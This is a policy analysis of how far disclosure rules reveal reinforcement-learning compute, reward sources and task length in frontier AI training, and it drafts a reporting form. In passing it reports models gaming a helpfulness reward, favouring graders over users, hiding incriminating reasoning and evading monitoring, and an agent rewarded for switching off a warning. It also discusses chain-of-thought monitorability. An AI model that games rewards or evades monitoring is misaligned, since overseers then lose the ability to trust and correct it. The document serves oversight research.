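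A negative remainder at least shows that something is wrong. Errors that happened to cancel would be worse. For example, if a model used half of its parameters for each token, and its developer used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, the analyst would calculate a remainder of zero.

It may be possible to estimate a model's active parameter count from its reported inference compute. Providers must report how much compute the model uses for a sample task of their choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, should need about 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP for that task. Dividing the reported compute by 200,000, which is two operations times 100,000 tokens, gives the active parameter count.

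This estimate of active parameters only works if the outputs in the sample task are short. Attention takes more compute per token as a text gets longer, and Epoch AI estimates that in DeepSeek-V3 it takes as much compute as the rest of the model once about 5,000 tokens precede the current one. If the provider generated a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each, the analyst would get about 41 billion active parameters, which is close enough. If it generated a single text of 100,000 tokens, the analyst would get roughly 400 billion. The form asks for a description of the task, but a provider could describe it as "generating 100,000 tokens", which wouldn't tell the analyst how long each output was.

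### What else is in the remainder

Even a correct remainder overstates RL compute, because it also includes fine-tuning on examples and the generation of synthetic data that the developer keeps private. The Commission wants the compute for generating that data counted.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than RL. For the Olmo 3 series, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* estimates that generating synthetic data emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 39 tonnes for all the post-training that followed the shared base models, including the RL. Emissions are only a rough guide to operations, but that imprecision probably doesn't account for a 17-fold gap. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, published its training data, so it could leave the compute used to generate that data out of its total. A company that kept the same data private would have to count that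 compute, and an analyst might mistake most of it for RL.

The token count is also ambiguous. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, a mix of 6 trillion selected from it, and a pre-training run of 5.5 trillion for the 32-billion-parameter model. Any of these could be called the size of the training data, but only the last belongs in the formula. An analyst who used the pool would overestimate pre-training compute by more than 60% and conclude that no compute was left for RL.

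Repeated text causes the opposite mistake. The Commission's example model was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. If its provider entered 61 billion as the size of the data, the analyst would attribute more than 99% of the model's compute to later stages.

The token count may also include post-training data. If 1.0 × 10^13 of the 5.0 × 10^13 tokens in the earlier example were RL rollouts, pre-training took only 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the remainder is 60% of the total, not the 50% the analyst calculated by treating all the tokens as pre-training data. Counting rollouts more thoroughly therefore makes a provider's RL share look smaller.

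The same arithmetic is more useful for checking the total. If a provider reported 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the dense model in the example, the analyst would know that either the total was too low to cover pre-training alone or another entry was wrong. This check is an easy first step towards being able to verify compute claims, which the November open letter summarised by Uuk called for.

### A test on two open models

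DeepSeek-R1 is a good test of the method because DeepSeek has published figures for both stages, though it wouldn't have to file the form for this model, which is openly released and below 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours of chip time, and extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the reasoning model, reports another 147,000 hours. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, a forerunner trained with RL alone; 5,000 to preparing data for fine-tuning; and 41,000 to R1 itself.

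If DeepSeek had calculated its compute for a filing by multiplying all 2.93 million hours by the chips' peak speed and the 23% utilisation that Epoch AI calculated for pre-training, it would have reported 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who somehow knew the active parameter count would subtract 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, leaving 9% of the total. With the 30% margin, that share could be anything from zero to 30%.

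The two RL projects took 4.8% of the chip-hours, so the analyst's best guess is almost twice the real figure. Nearly half of the remainder went to the work on longer texts. R1-Zero was a separate model, whose cleaned-up outputs helped to train R1. If DeepSeek treated R1-Zero as a parent model and left it out of the total, RL would be about 1.5% of the total.

RL added little to the number of operations used to train R1-Zero. The model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, or 5.3 million rollouts. If rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens and each token took eight operations per active parameter, RL used 0.2% as many operations as pre-training. If every rollout had reached the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, the figure would be about 2%, plus the extra operations for attention. If a developer reported its total operations to two significant figures, the total could be the same with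 or without an RL run of this size.

Olmo 3 is a useful second case because it is a dense model, for which the form's parameter count is the right one to use. Training its largest reasoning model took 1.12 million chip-hours through the end of the shared base model, and another 97,000 for the preference tuning and RL that followed.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, by formula | 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP |
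| Total the developer might report | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Share left after subtraction | 9% | 12% |
| Range with a 30% error | 0% to 30% | 0% to 32% |
| Actual RL share, in chip-hours | 4.8% | Just under 8%, with preference tuning |
| Actual RL share, in operations | 0.2% to 2%, for R1-Zero | About 0.5% |

The last two rows differ largely because the chips that updated the model in Olmo 3's RL sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new rollouts.

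Both models date from 2025, when most RL runs were small. The method would do better on a current model whose developer had spent half of its compute on RL, because the analyst could at least rule out that RL used no compute. But the method failed on these two models even with better information than the form provides.

Outsiders' estimates have been less accurate without any filing to work from. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Epoch AI estimated that the main RL run had taken 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth as much as pre-training. DeepSeek hadn't said how many rollouts it used per step, so Epoch AI borrowed a figure of 65,536 from one of the company's earlier projects, warning that this was the biggest source of uncertainty and might be double the real number. DeepSeek later published the real number, 512, which is 128 times smaller. On Epoch AI's other assumptions, the estimate was about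 a hundred times too high, an error that one line about batch size would have prevented. Before DeepSeek published the number, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had used the estimate as a baseline for thinking about OpenAI's o1.

That article also explains why an analyst can't infer the amount of RL from how well a model reasons. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 on some benchmarks, although its RL took less than 1% as much compute as pre-training the original base model. Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by other models, including R1.

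### From compute to rollouts

Even if the analyst establishes that the whole remainder in the first example, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, was RL, that doesn't show how many attempts the model made. At eight operations per parameter per token, the developer could have trained on about 3.8 × 10^13 tokens of rollouts. If the method also used a frozen reference copy of the model, for which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds two more operations per parameter, the number of tokens falls to 3.0 × 10^13. The model could therefore have made 3.8 billion rollouts averaging 10,000 tokens without a reference copy, or 300 million averaging 100,000 tokens with one.

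Wilhelm and Kao (2026) argue in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that a single figure for RL compute is inadequate because it doesn't show how the compute was divided among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with roughly equal compute budgets and different kinds of reward. When simple rules did the scoring, the runs with the highest reward often used about 72% of the budget on updates. When a second model scored the reasoning steps, that share fell to about 44%, partly because running the scoring model took a noticeable share of the budget.

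The percentages come from a few runs on one family of models, so they may not apply to commercial models, though the accounting probably does. Test scripts use almost none of a model's compute, while a large judge model uses a lot, so a developer that reported scoring separately would also reveal something about where its rewards came from. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that researchers publish all three figures along with the total, but the form has no place for them.

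### Two answers about reward

No arithmetic can recover the reward design, so the analyst has to rely on the provider's description of the training process. A very short answer would probably be enough to comply:

> We pre-trained the model to predict the next token in a large body of text and code. We then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it more capable, helpful and safe.

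DeepSeek's paper contains the material for a much fuller answer, which still fits easily within the recommended 400 words:

> We fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. We then used RL in two stages, with more fine-tuning in between. In the first stage, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, of up to 32,768 tokens each. In maths, coding and logic, we used fixed rules to check the final answer against an answer key or a set of tests. We did not score whether the reasoning was sound. We also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the required tags and for keeping it in the right language. The second stage lasted 1,700 training steps. In the last 400, we added general requests and used two learned reward models to score the responses. One scored only the final summary, for helpfulness. The other scored the whole response, including the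 reasoning, for safety.

| What the analyst wants to know | From the short answer | From the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Were the rewards outcome-based? | Nothing | Mostly, in maths, coding and logic. Reward models scored general requests. |
| How long were the tasks? | Nothing | Up to 32,768 tokens per attempt in the first stage. The average is missing. |
| Did anything score the written reasoning? | Nothing | Yes, for its format, language and safety, but not for its soundness |

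The full answer would help with both questions that divide researchers who study scheming. An attempt of the maximum length takes around eleven minutes at about 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. A model trained on nothing longer has had little practice at pursuing distant goals. The safety score is less reassuring, because it rewarded the model for keeping unsafe-looking thoughts out of its written reasoning. DeepSeek avoided this problem with its helpfulness score by applying it only to the summary, to interfere less with the underlying reasoning.

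The paper also gives DeepSeek's reasons for these choices, which would fit the form's field for the rationale behind key decisions. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for maths and code because it had found that models exploit them in large RL runs. It limited the helpfulness reward to the last 400 steps for a similar reason. In one run, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell. An analyst would know from this that the model had learned to game the helpfulness reward at least once.

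Some answers sound more informative than they are. A provider could write that it used "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a common term for RL in which a program or an answer key checks the result, and this would be true of most of R1's training. But an analyst could easily and wrongly conclude from it that nothing had scored the written reasoning.

### What each regime could reveal

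The table below shows how each regime treats four facts: whether the developer used RL, how much, what the rewards came from, and how long the tasks were. "Required" means that the developer must record or report the fact, at least in general terms. "On request" means that officials can ask for it, or could have under rules that have lapsed or never took effect. "Incidental" means that no item covers the fact directly, but an honest answer to another item might include it.

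Only the EU's Model Documentation Form and Model Report require developers to disclose any of these facts, and both require only a general mention of RL. No regime requires developers to report the amount of RL, the source of the rewards or the length of the tasks. The entries for Article 91 are less certain than they look, because officials would have to justify each question.

| Filing or power | RL use | RL amount | Reward source | Task length |
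|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification at 10^25 FLOP | Incidental | Incidental | Absent | Absent |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Required | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental |
| EU public summary of training content | Incidental | Absent | Incidental | Absent |
| EU Model Report | Required | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental |
| EU information request under Article 91 | On request | On request | On request | On request |
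| California and New York frameworks and transparency reports | Incidental | Absent | Incidental | Absent |
| California and New York internal-use summaries and incident reports | Incidental | Absent | Incidental | Absent |
| California training-data documentation (AB 2013) | Incidental | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| New York disclosure statement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| New York power to add reporting requirements | Possible by new rule | Possible by new rule | Possible by new rule | Possible by new rule |
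| US executive order of 2023 and draft rule of 2024 (no longer active) | On request | On request | On request | On request |
| US draft rule on foreign cloud customers (never final) | Incidental | Incidental | Absent | Absent |
| White House accord of 2026 (voluntary) | Incidental | Absent | Incidental | Absent |

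## What developers have disclosed in practice about compute, RL and rewards

No Model Report, internal-use summary or completed documentation form appears to have become public. Outsiders have to rely on what developers publish with their models, as California has required since January 2026, and on what outside evaluators are free to report. Both sources contain little about how much RL a model received. Facts about rewards come out more often, usually because a developer wants to explain a safety result or advertise an improvement.

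### System cards and model cards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs, one of which is about how to compare test scores. In another, OpenAI describes its reasoning models in general, not Astra specifically, and writes that they "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning" and learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The section doesn't give total compute or any figure for RL, and it doesn't describe what was rewarded in training.

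Other parts of the card are more informative. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from its pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The company evidently changed what it rewarded, but the card's overview doesn't explain how. OpenAI also describes training Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and testing it partly against attackers it had not faced in training. These passages contain more about how Astra came to resist attacks than about how it came to write software, an imbalance that the EU's code allows.

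Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights. Anthropic describes their training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It also mentions weaknesses, including in some areas of child safety, that it hopes to fix when training later models. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on monitoring the model's internal activity across RL transcripts, which at least confirms that Anthropic used RL.

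In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. One rough outside estimate of Mythos's training compute, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, is 10^27 FLOP, which is ten times California's threshold. The estimate doesn't separate RL from pre-training.

Google disclosed slightly more in its mid-2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, writing that it had given RL more compute than before and had focused on rewards that a program can verify and rewards that a model generates. In its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, xAI named human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by a model. When it launched Grok 4 a month earlier, xAI said it had run RL on the model "at pretraining scale". This is probably the closest any of these companies has come to publishing RL's share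 of training compute, which would be about 50% if RL and pretraining used equal amounts. Google and xAI have both released newer models since.

In April 2025, Meta published the number of chip-hours it used to pre-train Llama 4, but not the number it used for the RL that followed. A year later, when it introduced the closed model Muse Spark, it disclosed that RL had rewarded correct answers and penalised long thinking. The penalty applies to the length of the written reasoning, not its content, but it still matters to anyone who relies on reading that reasoning, because there may be less of it.

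| Developer and model | Total compute | RL use | Amount of RL | Source of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | None in the training section | Yes | None in the training section | "Grading", without details |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Withheld | Yes | Withheld | One fact about an error, described below |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | No figure | Yes | More than before | Verifiable answers and model-generated rewards |
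| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | No figure | Yes | "At pretraining scale" | People, verifiable answers and model grading |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) and Muse Spark (2026) | Chip-hours for Llama 4's pre-training | Yes | No figure | Correctness, less a penalty for long thinking (Muse Spark) |

No law required xAI or Meta to publish the entries in the last two columns. xAI promoted its model partly by saying that its RL run was very large. A company whose RL run was small, or whose rewards had gone wrong, would have less reason to volunteer the same information.

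### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic survey of such disclosures is an index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which has graded major developers on 100 indicators since 2023, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their flagship models. CRFM's researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

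*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Training compute, training data and the effects of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The fall in the average overstates how much individual companies reduced their disclosure. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored below the average. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. The scores also do not show the effect of California's law, which was not yet in force. Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) dates the fall to 2026, but the models graded were from 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.

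Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of zero for data acquisition methods. OpenAI's answer was that it had trained o3 on public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. In the training section of the Astra card, OpenAI lists no sources and refers only to "diverse datasets".

A company's overall score is a poor guide to what it discloses about RL, though. DeepSeek scored only 32 for R1, although it has published the model's batch size, chip-hours and kinds of reward (see the previous section). xAI, scored on Grok 3, tied for last, although it had already named its sources of reward in the Grok 4 model card by the time the index came out. A researcher interested in scheming would learn more from either company's documents than from those of several companies that scored higher.

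### Two cases in which a fact about rewards came out

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in April 2026, it reported that a technical error had given the code that calculated rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale.

Many developers try to keep a model's reasoning out of its scoring, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. The error doesn't prove that the model learned to do so, because reward code can have access to the reasoning without the reasoning changing the score. But the error weakens any argument that the model must be safe because its reasoning looks innocent. The total number of rollouts is also undisclosed, so the 8% could mean 80,000 rollouts in a run of one million or 8 million in a run of 100 million.

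No law appears to have required Anthropic to tell the public about the error. Anthropic could have left it out of the risk summary that SB 53 requires. The EU's code arguably requires developers to report such an error as a limit of their safety mitigations, but only in a Model Report that the public doesn't see, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act. Once Anthropic knew about the error, SB 53's rule against false statements made it risky to claim that it hadn't happened.

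The other case, the o3 experiment, became public through joint research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes models as increasingly favouring the grader's preferences over users' instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership, as RL progresses. No outside group could have run the experiment alone, because it needed checkpoints from the middle of a commercial RL run. The research disclosed an effect of OpenAI's rewards but not the rewards themselves, and again no filing requirement was involved.

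In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its own written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI told it to. Reward design is one possible cause, but in the overview OpenAI reports only the change and says it is still investigating. The European Commission may have been trying to learn more when it asked in November about models becoming harder to monitor.

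### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has probably seen more figures on RL than any other outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, more than three times what the Commerce Department expected a company to spend each year on the proposed federal reports. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

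In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included metrics on pre-training and RL, "training compute in each domain", benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR could have calculated RL's share of training compute if "domain" includes the stages of training. If it instead means subjects such as coding and mathematics, METR would still know how compute was divided among them.

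METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. This may well have included figures on RL compute, which would help a rival decide how to allocate its own compute.

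METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. The hidden evidence was not decisive, since much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

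The assessment concerned the speed of research, so RL compute was relevant and reward design much less so. METR's account of its access does not list reward code, rubrics or samples of RL tasks. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a similar gap. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. What training had rewarded was not one of the listed categories. The companies also approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

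METR may learn more from now on, because six of its staff have had access to Anthropic's internal tools since October, on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic calls this access "employee-like" but can require some redactions. Anthropic has not promised that METR will examine rewards.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

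OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, but two of them deal with RL directly. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Training material it can use | What it could reveal about RL |
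|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer's intentions | Training data, checkpoints, and records of changes made during training | Whether rewards encouraged subversion |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Rollouts, checkpoints and monitoring records from that run | How long rollouts were, and how often the model cheated |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transcripts from training and test runs | Little, except by example |
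| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to covering reward design. It will assess OpenAI's claim that "training did not incentivize subversion", which would be hard to do without examining what earned a high score. A team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives. If the reports are published without major redactions, they should contain more about a leading developer's rewards than any existing law would have made public.

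METR's work could help resolve the dispute over how long RL tasks are. Rohin Shah's doubt about scheming depends on these tasks lasting a month at most, and METR will be able to sample rollouts from OpenAI's largest run and measure their length. OpenAI has said that this run is the largest to date but has not published its size.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Information from conversations is harder to publish. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a scoring script once gave full marks to agents that had switched off a warning, Apollo could report this only if it found independent evidence or OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

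Transluce accepted a tighter restriction, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, though its staff will have access to at least one during six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

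Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

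For reward design, the restriction on conversations may be the more serious one. An assessor could use training data and code to see what a script scored, but the engineers know which scripts they abandoned and why.

### What officials may hold

The authorities may know much more than the public. The AI Office should have a Model Report for each systemic-risk model that a signatory has placed on the EU market since the duties began, along with compute notifications and replies to its requests since August. California's Office of Emergency Services should have several rounds of internal-use summaries. The Commerce Department received answers to its 2024 survey, but they are now badly out of date. New York's first filings are not due until January.

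Nobody outside these offices can check the filings. A researcher cannot find out whether a Model Report gives an RL share to two significant figures or only says "more RL than before", whether that statement is true, or in most cases whether the company sent the report at all. Officials are not much better able to check accuracy, since they also depend mainly on what developers tell them.

A report that Anthropic published in August 2026 illustrates how a public version can omit uncertainty expressed in the private one. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.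 METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The public sentence was defensible, but it would have misled readers about how close the call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned about the difference only because Anthropic had let METR read both versions. No outsider has been able to make the same comparison for a Model Report or an internal-use summary.

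Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects to this drift, arguing that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern disclosure "behind closed doors", which cannot create the trust that public disclosure can. The same complaint partly applies to the embedded assessments. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the White House accord's auditors have no duty to publish theirs. Mowshowitz wants Congress to ask for METR's full report on Anthropic, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

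## How the rules could ask directly, and the case against

A regulator could get most of what safety researchers want from a form with four questions. The table below is a draft of that form, with sample answers for the developer in the worked example. Suppose that test scripts scored 70% of the developer's rollouts, and that a judge as large as the model read the other 30% in full.

| Item | What the developer reports | Sample answer |
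|---|---|---|
| RL compute | Operations used to generate attempts, to score them and to learn from them, next to the total for all training | 4.0 × 10^23, 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, out of 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Reward sources | Share of generated tokens whose score came from an automatic check of the result, a learned model, people, or a combination | 70%, 30%, 0% and 0% |
| Task length | Tokens the model generates between the prompt and the final score | Half of all tokens came from rollouts of over 80,000 tokens, and 5% from rollouts of over 400,000 |
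| Written reasoning | Whether anything that set the score could read it, whether the developer intended this, and in what share of rollouts | Yes, on purpose, in 30% |

A reader could calculate from the first answer that RL took 16% of training compute. That figure wouldn't be very useful alone, since it could come from five-minute maths problems or from software projects that take a week. None of the answers reveals a prompt or a scoring script.

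### Making two companies count alike

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes compute as "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify" in *Regulating the AI Frontier*. That is truer of pre-training than of RL. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard even for total training compute, and noted that most estimates covered only the final pre-training run.

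The form would need to define RL by what happens in training, because companies use the term differently. One workable rule is to count any training in which a model attempts tasks and a score determines which attempts it learns from, or how strongly. Attempts by a copy or an earlier version would count if the released model learned from them. This would close the gap in the EU's rules that lets a developer run RL on a copy and leave it out.

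The rule is hard to apply where RL overlaps with synthetic data. Suppose the developer in the worked example does no conventional RL. Its model writes 2 × 10^12 tokens of solutions, a script grades them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best quarter. Generation takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and fine-tuning 3 × 10^23. One company would call this synthetic data and report no RL, while another would call it a simple form of RL and report 7% of the total. Under the proposed rule, both would report 7%.

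But the rule also covers things that few people would call RL. For example, it applies if a model rewrites web pages for pre-training and a filter scores them and discards the worst tenth. Limiting the rule to tasks that can succeed or fail doesn't help much, because a rewritten page can be better or worse too. The practical answer is probably to report data selected by score before training on a separate line. Companies might still disagree about which line an item belongs on, but a reader could add the two figures.

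*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists other cases that any count of compute has to settle. One is whether to count lost work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint. This form shouldn't count the lost work at all, because it did not shape the released model. Models that keep learning after release are harder to handle. If a model updates itself from customers' reactions, the same operations both serve the customer and generate a rollout, so counting all of them would greatly inflate the figure. In that case, the form could count only the updates, as long as the developer reported them separately.

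**Reward sources** need to be measured in a common unit. The draft uses tokens because running a judge takes a lot of compute. If the developer in the example divided up its RL compute instead, the judge's share would rise from 30% to 35%, even though it scored the same share of the work.

Combined scores need their own category because nominal weights can mislead. For example, a rollout might get 1 point for passing its tests and up to 0.1 from a reward model. When all sixteen attempts at a problem pass, only the reward model's scores differ, so they determine the whole update despite their small weight. Nearly everyone would report 0% for the "people" category, because human ratings mostly enter RL through a reward model. A note on what each learned model was trained to imitate would fix this.

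The median rollout is the wrong statistic for **task length** because it can hide the long rollouts that contain most of the tokens. If 90% of rollouts are 5,000 tokens long and 10% are 200,000, the median is 5,000, but the long rollouts contain 82% of the tokens. Under the draft, developers would therefore report how the tokens were divided among rollouts of different lengths. They should also report elapsed hours, because token counts miss some of what matters to the dispute about scheming, such as an agent spending two days waiting for experiments to finish. Both measures are harder to apply to teams of agents, where it is probably fairest to count from the first agent's prompt to the team's final score.

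The item on **written reasoning** can't be a plain yes or no, since Anthropic's error with its reward code would appear as "yes, by accident, in 8%". A "no" would establish that the developer didn't score the reasoning directly, but not that training left it trustworthy. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as a cause of reasoning that monitors can't rely on. It also mentions that the same model writes both the reasoning and the scored output, so pressure on one can indirectly affect the other.

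### Published proposals on written reasoning

More people have worked on that last problem than on RL reporting in general. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to test how well a monitor can use a model's written reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when making training decisions. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if the reasoning became harder to monitor during training.

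The industry has accepted part of this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, recommends that developers publish such tests once standard ones exist and, all else equal, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". It does not recommend publishing the raw reasoning, since developers would then have a reason to tidy it up.

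The obstacle is a collective action problem. According to *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a summary of Delaney, Guest and Araujo's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), no company wants to be the only one to accept an efficiency penalty in exchange for readable reasoning. The first remedy the summary discusses is a coordinated voluntary commitment.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that shared disclosure would help, because each company could see whether its rivals were paying the penalty too. They propose that developers report five things:

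- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant facts about the model's architecture
- how legible the reasoning is, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how far it reflects the computation that produced the answer
- what proportion of harmful actions the monitor misses
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. They left out "optimization pressure" on the reasoning, the candidate closest to the draft form's last item. It scored 5 for how much it would reveal but 1 for whether outsiders could check it, and its total of 12 out of 25 was among the lowest. They also left out specifications of RL environments (the tasks and their scoring), which totaled 13.

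*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, deals with a risk that the draft form would miss. A standard model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write something down. Some newer designs pass information around internally for much longer, so a developer could truthfully report that it never scored the written reasoning, even though the model did its important thinking in steps it never wrote down. Redwood proposes that companies report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes.

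Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan come closest to asking about rewards. In a September 2026 essay that Davies and Bearman summarise, they call for more scrutiny of training practices to ensure they don't encourage opaque reasoning.

These proposals became more urgent that month, when OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman see the release as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. OpenAI's report also shows that a voluntary disclosure can include bad news.

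### Who could adopt the form, and when

| Route | Who decides | Timing | Is existing authority enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to a provider | The AI Office | Any time | Yes, if it can justify each question |
| Revised Form or code | The AI Office, with companies' agreement | No fixed date | Yes, for signatories |
| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | Yes for compute, probably for the rest |
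| New York regulation | DIGIT | Spring 2027 at the earliest | Probably |
| California's yearly review | The legislature, on a state department's advice | First advice due by 1 January 2027 | No |
| Federal audit standards | Nobody yet | No date | Only for voluntary standards |

The AI Office could send the four questions now, but only the companies it wrote to would answer. Revising the Model Documentation Form would make every signatory keep the answers on file. Under the AI Act, the AI Office's role is to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code that contains the Form, and companies could refuse to sign a stricter version. The Commission could act alone by stating in its guidelines that "what the model is designed to optimise for" includes what earned a high score in RL. Because the guidelines steer enforcement, this would also affect companies that haven't signed the code.

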